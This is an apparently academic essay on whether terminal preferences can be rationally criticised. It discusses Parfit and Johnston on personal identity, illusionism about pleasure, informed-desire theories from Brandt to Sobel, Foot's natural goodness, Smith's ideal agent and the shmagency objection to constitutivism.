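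He compares this with an imaginary community where couples always have twins, and where a child who loses a twin is psychologically damaged by growing up alone. If triplets are born, their parents shouldn't worry that the children lack twins, because what matters is having at least one sibling. The comparison helps less than it seems to, because these parents wanted each child to have a twin in order to protect the child, and having two siblings protects the child equally well. Someone who wants to survive for its own sake has no further purpose against which to check a substitute.

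Parfit does not expect all the old concern to pass to the new object. People look forward to their own pleasures and dread their own pains, but he says he would not look forward to the life of a replica. He thinks Reductionism may weaken this kind of anticipation and show it "to have no ground".

Mark Johnston replies that concern for oneself never depended on the deep fact. Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, explains that Johnston distinguishes "superlative" facts, such as the existence of a soul, from the "ordinary" fact that a person will still exist tomorrow. Reductionism denies only the superlative facts. People care about themselves, their friends and their families for their own sakes, and nobody thinks that friendship is justified only if friends have souls. Johnston thinks these concerns are reasonable unless someone gives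 a specific ground for doubting one of them.

Johnston supports this with a case about an astronaut. A machine makes a perfect replica of him for a one-way space mission, but the process leaves the original slightly confused and forgetful. The replica is now psychologically closer to the earlier astronaut than the original is. If only psychological continuity matters, the astronaut should have preferred to go himself and leave the replica at home. Johnston finds this bizarre, and even more so when the astronaut is a friend. The case is a problem for a purely psychological view, but Parfit also allows in his 1995 paper that having enough of the same brain may matter, and the original has that.

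Johnston also attacks the second premise directly, in an exchange that Hidalgo (2024) reconstructs in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*. Johnston argues that if materialism is true, all facts consist in facts about particles, and particles don't matter in themselves, so the premise implies that nothing matters. Parfit answers by restricting the premise to cases where the connection is conceptual. Someone who knows about every tree on a hill learns nothing about the hill on hearing that the trees form a copse, but someone who knows about every particle in a man's body still has much to learn about the man. Johnston objects that Reductionism is not a conceptual truth, since only experience could show that there are no souls. Hidalgo thinks this objection succeeds and turns to a more radical Buddhist form of reductionism. But Parfit claims only that the facts about identity follow for someone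 who already has "no false beliefs about what persons are". He could therefore say that experience rules out souls and that the remaining step is conceptual.

I find Johnston's account of ordinary cases persuasive.

Few people care about their own futures because of a theory about souls, and few would stop caring if they gave up the theory. The account helps less in unusual cases. Bělohrad gives the example of a person diagnosed with dementia who is deciding whether to sign an advance directive. Telling her to care about the later patient "because it will be you" begs the question, since informed people disagree about whether that patient will be her.

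### Pleasure if phenomenal consciousness is an illusion

Hume's chain of reasons for exercising could end with pleasure, and many people think of pleasure as a feeling that is good in itself. *Phenomenal consciousness* is the felt side of experience, such as what it is like to taste chocolate or have a toothache. Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. On their view, people have brain states that affect thought and behaviour, and introspection misrepresents these states as having a special felt quality. If illusionists are right, someone who wanted that quality for its own sake has never had what she wanted.

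Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019), sets out three options for an illusionist:

- Accept that only felt qualities could make anything good or bad. Nothing then has any value.
- Accept that felt qualities would have value if they existed, but hold that other things have value too.
- Deny that felt qualities would have value in themselves even if they existed.

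Kammerer, who is an illusionist, leans towards the middle option and argues that, if it is right, real pleasures are probably less good than people thought. On this view, they lack the quality that would have made them good. They could have the same value only if something else about them added exactly as much value, which he thinks would be an "amazing coincidence".

Whether the loss changes what anyone should do depends on what else has value. Suppose a woman values an evening of dancing at 8, only for the pleasure, and an evening of study at 5, only for the knowledge. If illusionism halves the value of pleasure, dancing falls to 4 and she should study. Kammerer points out in a footnote that someone who valued only pleasure could halve every number and make the same choices as before.

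An illusionist who wants to maintain that pleasure has its full value could say that pleasure is good because people like it or want it to continue. Kammerer tests this with the case of Andrei, who feels nothing but bliss for an hour each night while his brain and dispositions are exactly those of a man in agony. If liking and disliking depend only on how the brain works, Andrei dislikes his state as much as the man in agony does and should be just as badly off. Kammerer finds this conclusion intuitively unacceptable, which suggests that people value the feeling itself.

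Frankish replies in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism* (2024) that such intuitions are unreliable. When people imagine agony, they remember real pain, and if illusionism is true, real pain was always a complex set of bodily and mental reactions. When they imagine the same reactions without the feeling, they picture only a few of them, so the state seems less bad. Frankish also asks us to imagine the feeling of pain with none of the reactions. The sufferer would not be tense or distracted, would not want relief and would not even believe he was in pain. Frankish cannot imagine this, and doubts it would be worse than having all the reactions without the feeling.

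On this view, illusionists reject a theory about pleasure and pain but accept that pleasure and pain exist. Hippocrates likewise accepted that people had seizures when he denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction. The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that illusionists are just using the word "consciousness" for something else. Frankish replies that both sides can identify the state by example, such as the state someone enters when punched on the nose, and then disagree about its nature.

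This reply shows that an illusionist can consistently go on valuing pleasure. It is less helpful to someone who cared about the felt quality itself. She might accept everything Frankish says about the word "pleasure" and conclude that pleasure was never what she wanted. Kammerer argued in 2022 that phenomenal consciousness is probably insignificant for ethics, and in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024) he defends that claim against Leonard Dung.

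### Dropping, transferring and reinterpreting

The nun could respond to her discovery by dropping her aim and living by whatever else she cares about. She could transfer her devotion to a substitute, such as the poor people she used to help in God's name. Or she could reinterpret her aim, and decide that what she had called serving God was always serving the poor. Johnston and Frankish favour reinterpretation, while Parfit transfers most of his concern to psychological continuity and expects some of the rest to fade.

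Facts about the nun's past can count against the reinterpretation that she wanted to serve the poor all along. Suppose that, while she still believed, she would have left the poor at once if God had told her to live alone on a mountain. Then serving the poor was not what she had wanted, and if she devotes herself to them now, she has found a substitute. If she would have refused to go, the reinterpretation is more plausible. Often, though, there is no fact about what she would have done, because she never had to separate serving God from serving the poor. She then has to make her old aim more definite, as people do with other vague ends.

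Facts about words can't settle the matter either. Most people now say that epilepsy turned out to be a brain disorder, and that there turned out to be no witches, only persecuted women. Perhaps "God", like "witch", refers to nothing, while "pleasure", like "epilepsy", refers to something real that people have misunderstood. But someone could agree about what a word refers to and still find that she doesn't care about that thing.

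Transferring a preference raises a different difficulty, because the old preference gives no reason to adopt the substitute. If the nun cared about the poor only because God loved them, then helping them is worth nothing by her old standard if there is no God. She also has to decide what makes a substitute close to the original. By de Blanc's measure, the closest thing to praying to God is praying to nobody, but she may think kindness is closer because it was what she admired in God. God's nonexistence does not settle which kind of closeness is right, so she has to rely on other things she values, such as kindness, loyalty to her companions or having a purpose.

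A non-naturalist can disagree and say that some objects are worth caring about regardless of what the nun values. There may then be a correct substitute for serving God, but learning that God does not exist would not be enough to show her what it is. On a Humean view, only her remaining preferences can give her a reason to choose one thing over another, so an agent that had never wanted anything except to serve God would have no reason to choose a substitute, or even to regret lacking one.

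## What a person would want if fully informed

The nun wanted to serve something that does not exist, but more often people want real things that are unlike what they imagine. Suppose an actress wants fame for its own sake, not for the money or the better parts, and has only a vague idea of what it is like to be recognised everywhere. If she learned what that is like, she might stop wanting fame. Several philosophers have proposed that a preference is open to criticism if the person would lose it once fully informed. The proposal appeals to naturalists because what someone would want after learning certain facts is a question about her psychology.

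### Four versions of the proposal

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy". In this procedure, a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable times, without anyone telling her what to value. The actress might picture strangers photographing her at breakfast every day for years. If her desire for fame would fade as a result, Brandt counts it as irrational.

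Peter Railton, in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), a collection that opens with his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", instead appeals to what an improved version of the person would want. For a person A, the improved version, A+, is what A would become with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, no lapses in choosing means to ends, and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. What is good for A is, roughly, what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. Railton calls this A's "objective interest", and holds that it consists in the facts about A that would lead A+ to have that wish, such as what A's body needs and what A is able to enjoy. Something is *intrinsically* good for A if it is in A's objective interest without reference to any other interest, so the theory applies to terminal preferences.

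Railton's theory concerns welfare, which Fumagalli (2025) defines in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* as what is non-instrumentally good for individuals. But people also want things that are not good for them, and a father who knows all the facts may still want to give his daughter a kidney. Theories like Railton's therefore usually count only some informed desires towards a person's own good, and a preference is not mistaken just because satisfying it would leave the person worse off.

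David Lewis, who argued against Desire as Belief, holds in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989) that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully and accurately as possible. The actress would have to imagine fame correctly, but she would not need to know every truth about the world. Lewis's theory is naturalist and anti-realist, since it makes facts about value depend on what people would value. He admits that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been valuable if people had been differently disposed.

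Smith's version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), requires coherence as well as information. As Smith restates it, a person's intrinsic desires are immune to reasoned criticism only if they are suitably general and belong to a maximally coherent and unified set. For example, a man who wants to save an old church, an old mill and an old bridge, each for its own sake, could bring all three desires under a general concern for old buildings. He would then be under pressure to care about old barns too. Smith also thinks that someone who is pleased by the thought of a state of affairs because of what it is like in itself should be disposed to bring it about. The 1994 theory also required everyone's desires to converge under these conditions, but Smith now thinks the argument for convergence failed.

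### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves milk, which would remind him of home. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, but he would still want to want them if he were to take Lonnie's place. Railton concludes that clear fluids, not milk, are good for Lonnie.

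This looks like correcting an instrumental preference. Lonnie wants to feel better, and milk is a bad way to achieve that. Hume could agree. Suppose instead that Lonnie wants the taste of milk for its own sake. The news about dehydration shows that drinking milk would harm his health, which he also wants to protect. That gives Lonnie-Plus a reason to advise against the milk, but no reason to criticise Lonnie's liking for the taste. If milk had no bad effects on Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus would not object to it.

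Lonnie's preferences change later in the story. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to see a sign for 7-Up and drinks several bottles. The next morning he feels much better. After more trips and illnesses, he comes to want clear drinks when he is unwell abroad, and to dislike milk. Railton uses this to argue that people's interests help explain how their wants develop, because wants that lead to bad results tend to die out.

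Lonnie might even end up wanting 7-Up for its own sake. But he never learns why it helped, and the same process could have misled him. If the milk had been harmless and he had caught a stomach bug an hour after drinking it, he might have developed the same aversion. Railton accepts that desires learned this way may not match a person's good.

The actress is a better test because she lacks information about fame itself, rather than about its effects on something else she wants. A sceptic could still say that all along she wanted an enjoyable life and thought fame would provide one. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Donald Hubin similarly treats a person's disappointment at getting what she thought she wanted as a sign that she never wanted it intrinsically. This will be true of some people. But suppose that, before she learned what fame was like, the actress would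 have turned down an obscure life that she expected to enjoy just as much. Then she wanted fame for more than the enjoyment, and if accurate information would remove that desire, it would remove a terminal preference.

### Why the informed self is an adviser

Railton asks what a person's informed self would want the actual person to want, which makes the informed self an adviser rather than a model to copy. He does so because what the informed self wants for itself may not be good for the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That self would want to spend the evening on a theorem, but this does not make it a good evening for the labourer.

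Smith shows that a person's ideal counterpart may do one thing and advise the person to do another, even when both want exactly the same thing. A man wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Eating an apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, so his ideal counterpart eats the apple. But the man is tempted by the chocolate and can choose the apple only through a painful effort of self-control. Suppose the apple is worth 10 to him, the chocolate 7, and the effort −5. If he copies his counterpart, he gets 10 − 5 = 5. Taking the effort into account, the counterpart would advise him to eat the chocolate and get 7. If the effort were only −1, the counterpart would recommend the apple.

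However, an adviser needs some standard for giving advice. Shemmer points out that an informed self might want leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self, perhaps out of a perverse wish to see the actual self suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence is concern for someone's good, which the theory is supposed to define. Railton's wording deals with the perverse adviser, since Lonnie-Plus has to imagine taking Lonnie's place, where he would have to do the hard work himself.

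It does not deal with another of Shemmer's cases. Suppose that Lonnie-Plus converts to a religion while becoming fully informed, and that the evidence permits this conversion without requiring it. If he were in Lonnie's place, he would want to pray, so he wants Lonnie to want to pray. Lonnie can reasonably ask why he should care. Shemmer suggests that an adviser should recommend only what he could justify to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. This restriction would rule out the advice to pray, but it relies on a prior standard of what it is reasonable to want, which naturalists had hoped to get from facts about informed preferences.

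### Causes that are not reasons

Suppose a hospice nurse wants to comfort dying patients for its own sake. If she went through Brandt's procedure, she would picture their deaths vividly, again and again, until she was numb and no longer wanted to comfort them. Everything she pictured would be true and relevant, but none of it would show that comforting the dying is not worth wanting. Her desire would still be irrational by Brandt's definition. Allan Gibbard made this kind of objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), arguing that information can change what someone wants without giving her a reason for the change.

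Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. She also distinguishes two readings of the test. On the first, surviving the therapy makes a desire rational, so the nurse's desire is irrational by stipulation. On the second, some desires survive because they are already rational, and Brandt must explain what makes them so.

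Brandt anticipated part of this worry. With enough effort, a person could conceivably condition herself out of almost any desire, so he counted a desire as irrational only if repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this is no distinction, since what *would* happen is also hypothetical. That seems too quick, because a sugar lump would dissolve in water and a pebble would not, even if nobody ever puts either in water. Similarly, the nurse's actual psychology may determine what reflection would do to her, but this does not help Brandt in her case, because her desire would diminish.

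Railton's adviser handles the nurse's case somewhat better. The nurse's informed self would know that repetition had numbed her, and might want the actual nurse to go on caring about her patients. But she might also be too numb to mind whether the nurse does. Railton gives the informed self unlimited powers of thought and imagination, but these don't guarantee that she won't go numb.

Railton accepts that reason may not require people to adjust their desires to what they believe they would want if fully informed, and that the adjustment may be "merely psychological". He thinks a naturalist theory should start from such psychological facts. People who wonder whether something is good for them do tend to want it less when they learn that they would not want it if they knew more. The actress might well react this way. But if the nurse learned that she would stop caring about her patients only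 because she had gone numb, she would probably resolve to protect her concern for them. So even if we start from how people react, it matters how the information would change the preference.

### Too many lives for one viewpoint

A second objection is that nobody could be fully informed in the way these theories require. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published similar criticisms in 1995. To rank all the lives a person could lead, the informed self has to know what each would be like from the inside. But some experiences make others impossible. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many kisses can no longer experience one the way she would if it were her first.

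Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument as a choice between two kinds of judge. One lives through the possible lives in turn and remembers them all, so her memories affect how she experiences each later life. The other forgets each life before starting the next, so she experiences each one properly but never has two in mind at once, and her verdicts at different times may conflict.

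Gwern also collects several replies. Anton Tupa thinks a judge could assess a life by knowing the facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs to produce a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. Gwern adds that the objection works only if the judge must never make a mistake, and that no moral theory could meet that demand. This last reply is awkward for a theory on which the judge's preferences settle what is good, because it is unclear what the judge could be mistaken about if nothing else makes one life better than another.

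Assessing only one terminal preference avoids much of the difficulty, since the actress does not have to sample every possible life to learn what fame is like. But the order in which she learns things could still matter. Suppose that hearing about lonely celebrities first would put her off fame for good, while hearing about their friendships first would keep her keen even after she heard about the loneliness. The same information would then leave her with different preferences, so there would be no single answer to what she would want if fully informed. A commenter on Gwern's essay thinks such cases are harmless, since a good definition of "bald" also leaves some heads unclassified. That is a fair reply if the cases are rare, but nobody knows how often the order of learning matters.

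Rosati also thinks that even if someone could be fully informed, her informed self's judgements may lack authority, because they depend on her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. The actress, for example, might think she ought to be someone who doesn't need admirers. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals are part of what motivates a person, so her informed self can take them into account.

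### Why informed desires should count for more

Subjectivists believe that things are good for a person because she desires them. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why they should then prefer the desires she would have with more information to the ones she has now.

Enoch compares this with checking the battery in a watch. The check makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a flat battery could not make the reading inaccurate. Similarly, improving the actress's information would make sense if her desires were a way of detecting whether fame is good, but subjectivists think her desires make it good or bad for her. Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they must say that milk is good for Lonnie. If they rely on informed desires, they get better answers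 but have no principled reason for that choice. He exempts subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary concept of value, and Sobel observes that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all presented their theories this way.

Sobel replies that subjectivists have a principled reason to favour informed desires. Information helps a person see what her options are like, and what they are like is an ordinary fact that doesn't depend on what she wants. Similarly, people testing which ice cream someone likes best might have her cleanse her palate between flavours without having any view about which she ought to prefer. On Sobel's account, a desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option as it really is. Subjectivists who think that wanting something makes it good can therefore give priority to informed desires, because these are more truly desires for their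 objects. Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

The ice cream example is less helpful for terminal preferences, because the taster presumably wants a flavour she will enjoy and is only finding out which one that is. Sobel mentions this worry himself, but his main point applies well to the actress, who wanted fame as she imagined it and may never have wanted fame as it actually is.

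Sobel's argument does not apply to the nurse, who has sat with hundreds of dying patients and knows exactly what comforting them involves. If picturing their deaths over and over would still extinguish her desire to comfort them, it would be odd to conclude that she never really wanted to. The argument supports correcting false beliefs about what a person desires when those beliefs sustain the desire, but it gives us no reason to defer to every change that true information would cause.

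### Criticising a preference and changing it

Some preferences that look defective would survive any amount of information. The man who counts grass may have one. Parfit describes another person, who knows all the facts and wants to be in pain in the future. Parfit thinks this desire gives the person no reason even to go on having it. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, replies on behalf of Humeans that only desires a person endorses after deliberation provide reasons. Most people would not endorse a desire for pain, which would explain why they share Parfit's intuition, but the intuition may not hold for someone who would endorse it. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition, though it does not show that such a person has any reason to want pain. Brandt has no grounds for criticising a preference that survives his procedure, so anyone who thinks the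 desire for pain is mistaken needs a standard other than full information.

Information that would change a preference may also count against it, depending on why the preference would change. The facts about dying patients would change the nurse's preference without counting against it. But suppose the actress wanted fame because she imagined that being recognised by strangers would feel like being understood by them, and then learned that it feels more like being watched. She could then say that she had been wrong to want fame, not just that she no longer wanted it.

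Hume would say that only the actress's belief about fame was wrong, as he said about the fruit. To say that her preference was defective too, we need the further principle that a preference for something should not depend on a false idea of what that thing is like. She probably accepts this principle, since most people do not want to chase something they have misunderstood. If she does, the facts about fame give her grounds for criticising her own preference. But she could learn every fact about fame without learning that the principle is true.

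## Standards drawn from human nature and from agency

Even if the actress learned every fact about fame, she would still need a standard for deciding whether fame is worth wanting. That standard might come from the kind of thing she is. We can tell that a blunt kitchen knife is a bad one because we know what kitchen knives are for. Nobody made the actress for a purpose, but she is a human being and an agent. Some philosophers think being human supplies a standard, and others think being an agent does.

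### What makes a wolf defective

The philosopher Philippa Foot (2001), in *Natural goodness*, builds on an observation by her student Michael Thompson about sentences such as "humans have 32 teeth". The sentence means more than that some humans have 32 teeth, but not that all or even most do, since few people have the full set. Thompson thinks such sentences describe how a kind of living thing lives, and that they give us a standard for judging individuals. Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, gives the example of a worker bee without a sting, which is defective because worker bees have stings, while a wolf without a sting is normal.

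In judging whether an organism is defective, Foot counts only features that play a part in the life of its species, which for plants and animals means growth, self-maintenance and reproduction. Hearts make a sound as they pump, but there would be nothing wrong with a silent heart that pumped well. A peacock needs its bright tail to attract a mate, but as far as Foot knows, a blue tit could do without its patch of blue. The standard depends on the part a feature usually plays, so a slow deer is defective even if a faster one happens to run into a trap, as Levy (2009) notes. A defect also need not harm the animal that has it. A wolf that eats with the pack but will not hunt with it is defective, although it may be well fed.

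Foot holds that the same form of judgement applies to the human will. In the interview *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009), she points out that animals with a taste for alcohol would probably drink themselves to death given enough of it, whereas people can see what alcohol does and restrain themselves. Humans therefore need temperance, just as deer need speed. They also need to rely on one another, so someone who sees no reason to keep a promise has a defective will, much as the free-riding wolf is defective.

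This standard applies to ends as well as means. Foot asks her interviewer about a young smoker who cares whether he will be well dressed at 40 but not whether he will be healthy. His preferences may be consistent, but she thinks it is hard to deny that he is being silly. She then challenges anyone who agrees to explain why practical rationality should include prudence but leave out justice and charity, when human beings need all three.

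Her challenge works against people who think that prudence is rationally required and morality is optional. Foot herself held that view in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018). But the challenge does not work against Hume, who thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good. He would have no more grounds for calling the smoker irrational than for calling the wolf irrational.

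### Traits that evolution favours

Millum argues that Foot's way of judging the will gives the wrong results. On his account, the function of a trait is roughly the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Selection seldom pushes a trait to its limit. Deer with longer legs and less fat would be faster, but they would take longer to grow up and have smaller energy reserves. Millum thinks virtues involve similar trade-offs.

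Suppose two farmers share a field for ten seasons. Each gets 3 sacks of grain in a season when both work, and 1 sack when neither does. If only one works, the one who doesn't gets 5. The first farmer works until his partner cheats him, and then never works again. If the partner works every season, he gets 10 × 3 = 30 sacks. If he never works, he gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. He does best by working for nine seasons and cheating in the last, when he gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 in total.

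For similar reasons, Millum expects selection to favour people who keep promises to friends and business partners but break them to strangers when nobody will find out. Someone who never took advantage of the vulnerable would then be defective, like a deer whose legs were too long. Since this is absurd as a moral judgement, Millum concludes that being morally good is not a matter of functioning well.

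Foot and Thompson reply that statements about how a species lives are not about its evolutionary past. This seems right about what such statements mean, since people knew that hearts pump blood long before Darwin. But Millum answers that without appealing to evolution, Foot and Thompson have no clear way to test claims about function, such as whether a stag's antlers are for fighting off predators or rival stags.

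Foot's better reply is that human good is not the same as survival and reproduction. She thinks that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be defective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she believes that people already have some understanding of what a good human life is, which informs their judgements about good reasoning. Cheating a stranger may help someone leave more descendants without being part of such a life.

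This avoids Millum's conclusion but weakens the comparison with the wolf. Biologists can learn what wolves need by watching them, but watching people won't show whether a woman who gives up having children to paint has chosen well. Scott Woodcock presents Foot with a dilemma of this kind: either natural norms sometimes support immoral conduct, or she relies on a standard that does not come from nature. Jordan defends Foot by accepting that her standard goes beyond what is typical of the species and arguing that this does not harm her theory. Even if Jordan is right, ordinary facts about how humans live will not be enough to show that the painter's end is mistaken.

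The wolf's case may not be clear either. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Section 4.4.2, "Good Roots and Good Wolves"*, Hare argues that whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances, so there is no definite answer to how common it should be in a species. A pack might do well with one member that never hunts.

### Why care about being a good human?

Even if we knew what a good human being was like, the painter could still ask why she should try to be one. Hlobil and Nieswandt discuss several versions of this objection in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*. Something can be a defective member of its kind even if there is no reason to improve it. For example, it makes sense to say that a batch of land mines is defective and ought to stay that way. John McDowell adds that reason allows people, unlike other animals, to step back from their nature and ask whether to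 go along with it.

Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that Foot never asks anyone to aim at being a good human. They distinguish a reason for acting from an explanation of why it is a reason. Suppose a friend helped a man get a job. Her help is his reason to thank her. Foot can say this is a reason because people need to respond to help with gratitude to live well together. But he can be fully justified in thanking her without knowing this philosophical explanation or ever having thought about human nature. Similarly, someone can draw a valid conclusion in mathematics without being able to prove that the form of inference is valid.

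This is a good answer to someone who accepts that human nature determines what counts as a reason but demands a further reason to care, though it is less helpful to someone who doubts that human nature determines this. Hlobil and Nieswandt accept that we cannot learn what human flourishing is by observation alone, because we have to know something about good reasons before we can tell which people are flourishing. They think we get this knowledge mainly from our upbringing. A man who learned as a child that counting grass is a good way to spend a life would therefore start his study of human nature from different assumptions and might reach different conclusions.

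Hlobil and Nieswandt also accept that if a similar but different species had evolved, its members might have had different reasons from ours. A standard drawn from agency would not vary in this way, because it would apply to agents of every species.

### Smith's ideal agent

Smith relied in 1994 on the convergence of everyone's desires, but he now tries to derive such a standard without it. He begins with Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that some kinds allow us to rank their members from best to worst. A parasite lives off a host, so a good parasite does this successfully. Calling it good does not imply approval, and Smith assumes nothing about morality at this stage.

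Smith argues that "agent" is also such a kind. An agent is a being whose desires and beliefs about means produce its behaviour. Babies, magpies and great white sharks are all agents, though he thinks only beings who can understand criticism have normative reasons. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and do so *robustly*, which means that they would also do it in different circumstances and that their success is not due to luck.

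Self-control makes an agent more robust. Smith imagines an agent who pinches himself whenever what he believes he has most reason to do is not what he most wants to do. The pain changes his desires so that they match his belief. Someone who would instead act against that belief is a worse agent, even if the situation never arises.

A Humean could accept all this. On the Humean view, a person's ideal counterpart has the person's own terminal preferences, made general and coherent, along with self-control and full knowledge of how to satisfy them. Smith objects that such an agent's success would be fragile.

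Suppose a young boxer wants to win a title for its own sake and doesn't care what happens to him afterwards. The fights will damage his brain so badly that by fifty he will no longer be able to plan or control himself. If he has most reason to fight now, then fighting will destroy his later ability to do what he has most reason to do. Other agents can also threaten that ability, since a rival who wants the same title might drug him before the match.

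The Humean can stipulate that an ideal boxer would care about his later self and would have rivals who left him alone. But the Humean must also say that a boxer who did not care about his later self would be doing nothing wrong, as long as his desires were general and coherent. Smith finds this paradoxical, because the boxer could not then be criticized for lacking a desire that he needs to succeed reliably as an agent.

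Smith makes these desires part of the standard instead. He argues that an ideal agent must have two terminal preferences:

- that everyone has the capacities to satisfy their desires and to learn how to do so
- that he himself does not interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, unless that use would interfere with someone else.

"Everyone" includes the agent's own later self. Smith also supposes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. On this account, if the boxer stopped caring about his future, he would be open to criticism, and he could use self-control to stop fighting. His rival could likewise use self-control to leave him alone. Smith concludes that ideal agents would more robustly do what they have most reason to do on this account than on the Humean one, and that this is a strong reason to prefer it.

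The account is naturalist because it relies only on desires, beliefs, dispositions and facts about what agents would do in various circumstances. Smith does not rule out non-natural facts, but he thinks a theory that explains as much without them is better. The account is anti-Humean because it gives every agent capable of having normative reasons a reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever that agent wants. A person who lacks the preferences to help and not to interfere is open to criticism even if her other desires are perfectly coherent. Smith still keeps Hume's view of motivation, on which actions come from desires together with beliefs about means.

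The hardest step to accept is from what an agent needs to what an agent must want for others. The boxer needs his rival to leave him alone, but it does not obviously follow that he is a worse agent if he drugs his rival. A tapeworm that starves other tapeworms is not a worse parasite for doing so. Smith could answer that if the standard for agents requires the rival to show restraint, it must require the same of the boxer. But this assumes that the standard is meant to help all agents succeed together, whereas we judge parasites one at a time. Smith says only that his account is better than the Humean one, and leaves the argument that it is the best for another occasion.

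### Agents and "shmagents"

*Constitutivism* is the view that some standards bind every agent because meeting them is part of being an agent. J. David Velleman defends a version on which action has a constitutive aim. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, compares this to chess. People who move the pieces without trying to checkmate their opponents are not playing chess. Similarly, in Velleman's theory, people count as acting only if they aim at intelligibility, which roughly means trying to do what makes sense to them. If all action has this aim, Velleman can judge actions by how well they achieve it.

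Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objects by asking why anyone should care about this aim. Suppose a woman is playing chess when the building starts to collapse. Moving her rook may still be the correct chess move, but she should get up and run. The rules of chess give her a reason to move the rook only if she has a reason to keep playing. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is essential to agency. If the shmagent is told that she cannot count as acting unless she aims at intelligibility, she replies that she does not mind. Enoch concludes that constitutivists must also show that there is a reason to be an agent, and that this reason cannot come from agency itself.

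One common answer is that nobody can opt out of agency. Christine Korsgaard, another constitutivist, calls agency "our plight", and Paul Katsafanas argues that any attempt to avoid acting would itself be an action. Silverstein rejects this answer because people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. They may be unable to give up agency on purpose without performing one last action, but a man also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, and that doesn't make him trapped there. Enoch adds that being unable to avoid something does not give it any authority. Someone falling from a great height cannot stop falling, but this doesn't show that she ought to fall.

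Velleman and Luca Ferrero give a better version of the answer. They argue that a person who asks for reasons is already engaged in practical reasoning and is therefore an agent. Silverstein develops this by separating two questions the shmagent might be asking.

An agent can sensibly ask whether to go on being an agent, and the question is often important. A patient may wonder whether to have a general anaesthetic, and a soldier may wonder whether to throw himself on a grenade. But agents can use the standards of agency to answer such questions, and the answer can be to stop being an agent. If all action aimed at pleasure, for example, the best way to get pleasure might sometimes be to go to sleep.

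Silverstein thinks it makes no sense to ask whether someone who is not an agent has a reason to become one, because only a being that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. On this view, nobody has a reason to wake up in the morning, because nobody who is asleep can wake up for a reason. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* defends the related claim that agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent.

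This defence succeeds only if the shmagent is incapable of acting for reasons. Imagine a woman who makes plans, weighs her options and keeps her appointments, but doesn't care whether her life makes sense to her. Most people would say that she acts for reasons. Velleman would have to say either that she cares about intelligibility without realising it, or that she doesn't really act. Silverstein points out that this is a dispute about what action is, and that Enoch had promised to accept constitutivist views of action for the sake of argument. This is a fair reply to Enoch's objection as he states it, but it doesn't make Velleman's account of action more plausible.

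Smith, by contrast, allows that someone can be an agent without the desires to help and not to interfere. On his view, the ruthless boxer is an agent but not an ideal one, so the boxer can intelligibly ask why he should care about being a better one. Smith could borrow the reply that Hlobil and Nieswandt give on Foot's behalf, and say that the standard for agents explains why other people's needs are reasons for the boxer but is not itself a further reason. But the boxer would accept this explanation only if he already accepted Smith's account of the ideal agent.

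### What these standards say about particular ends

Even if these objections fail and agency does have its own standard, that standard would still allow most terminal preferences. Smith says that, apart from helping and not interfering, each of us decides how to live based on whatever terminal preferences we happen to have. He used to think this arbitrariness was a problem, but he now thinks it makes choosing a way of life possible. On this view, the man who counts blades of grass should stop to help if his neighbour collapses, but he may resume counting once she is safe.

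Smith's two requirements are also vague. He admits that his argument largely leaves open how much weight to give to helping, not interfering and doing what one wants. He suggests that people could agree on social rules to settle this, or use further philosophical argument to make the requirements more precise. So the argument may show that the boxer should care about his later self without showing whether he should retire now or after one more fight.

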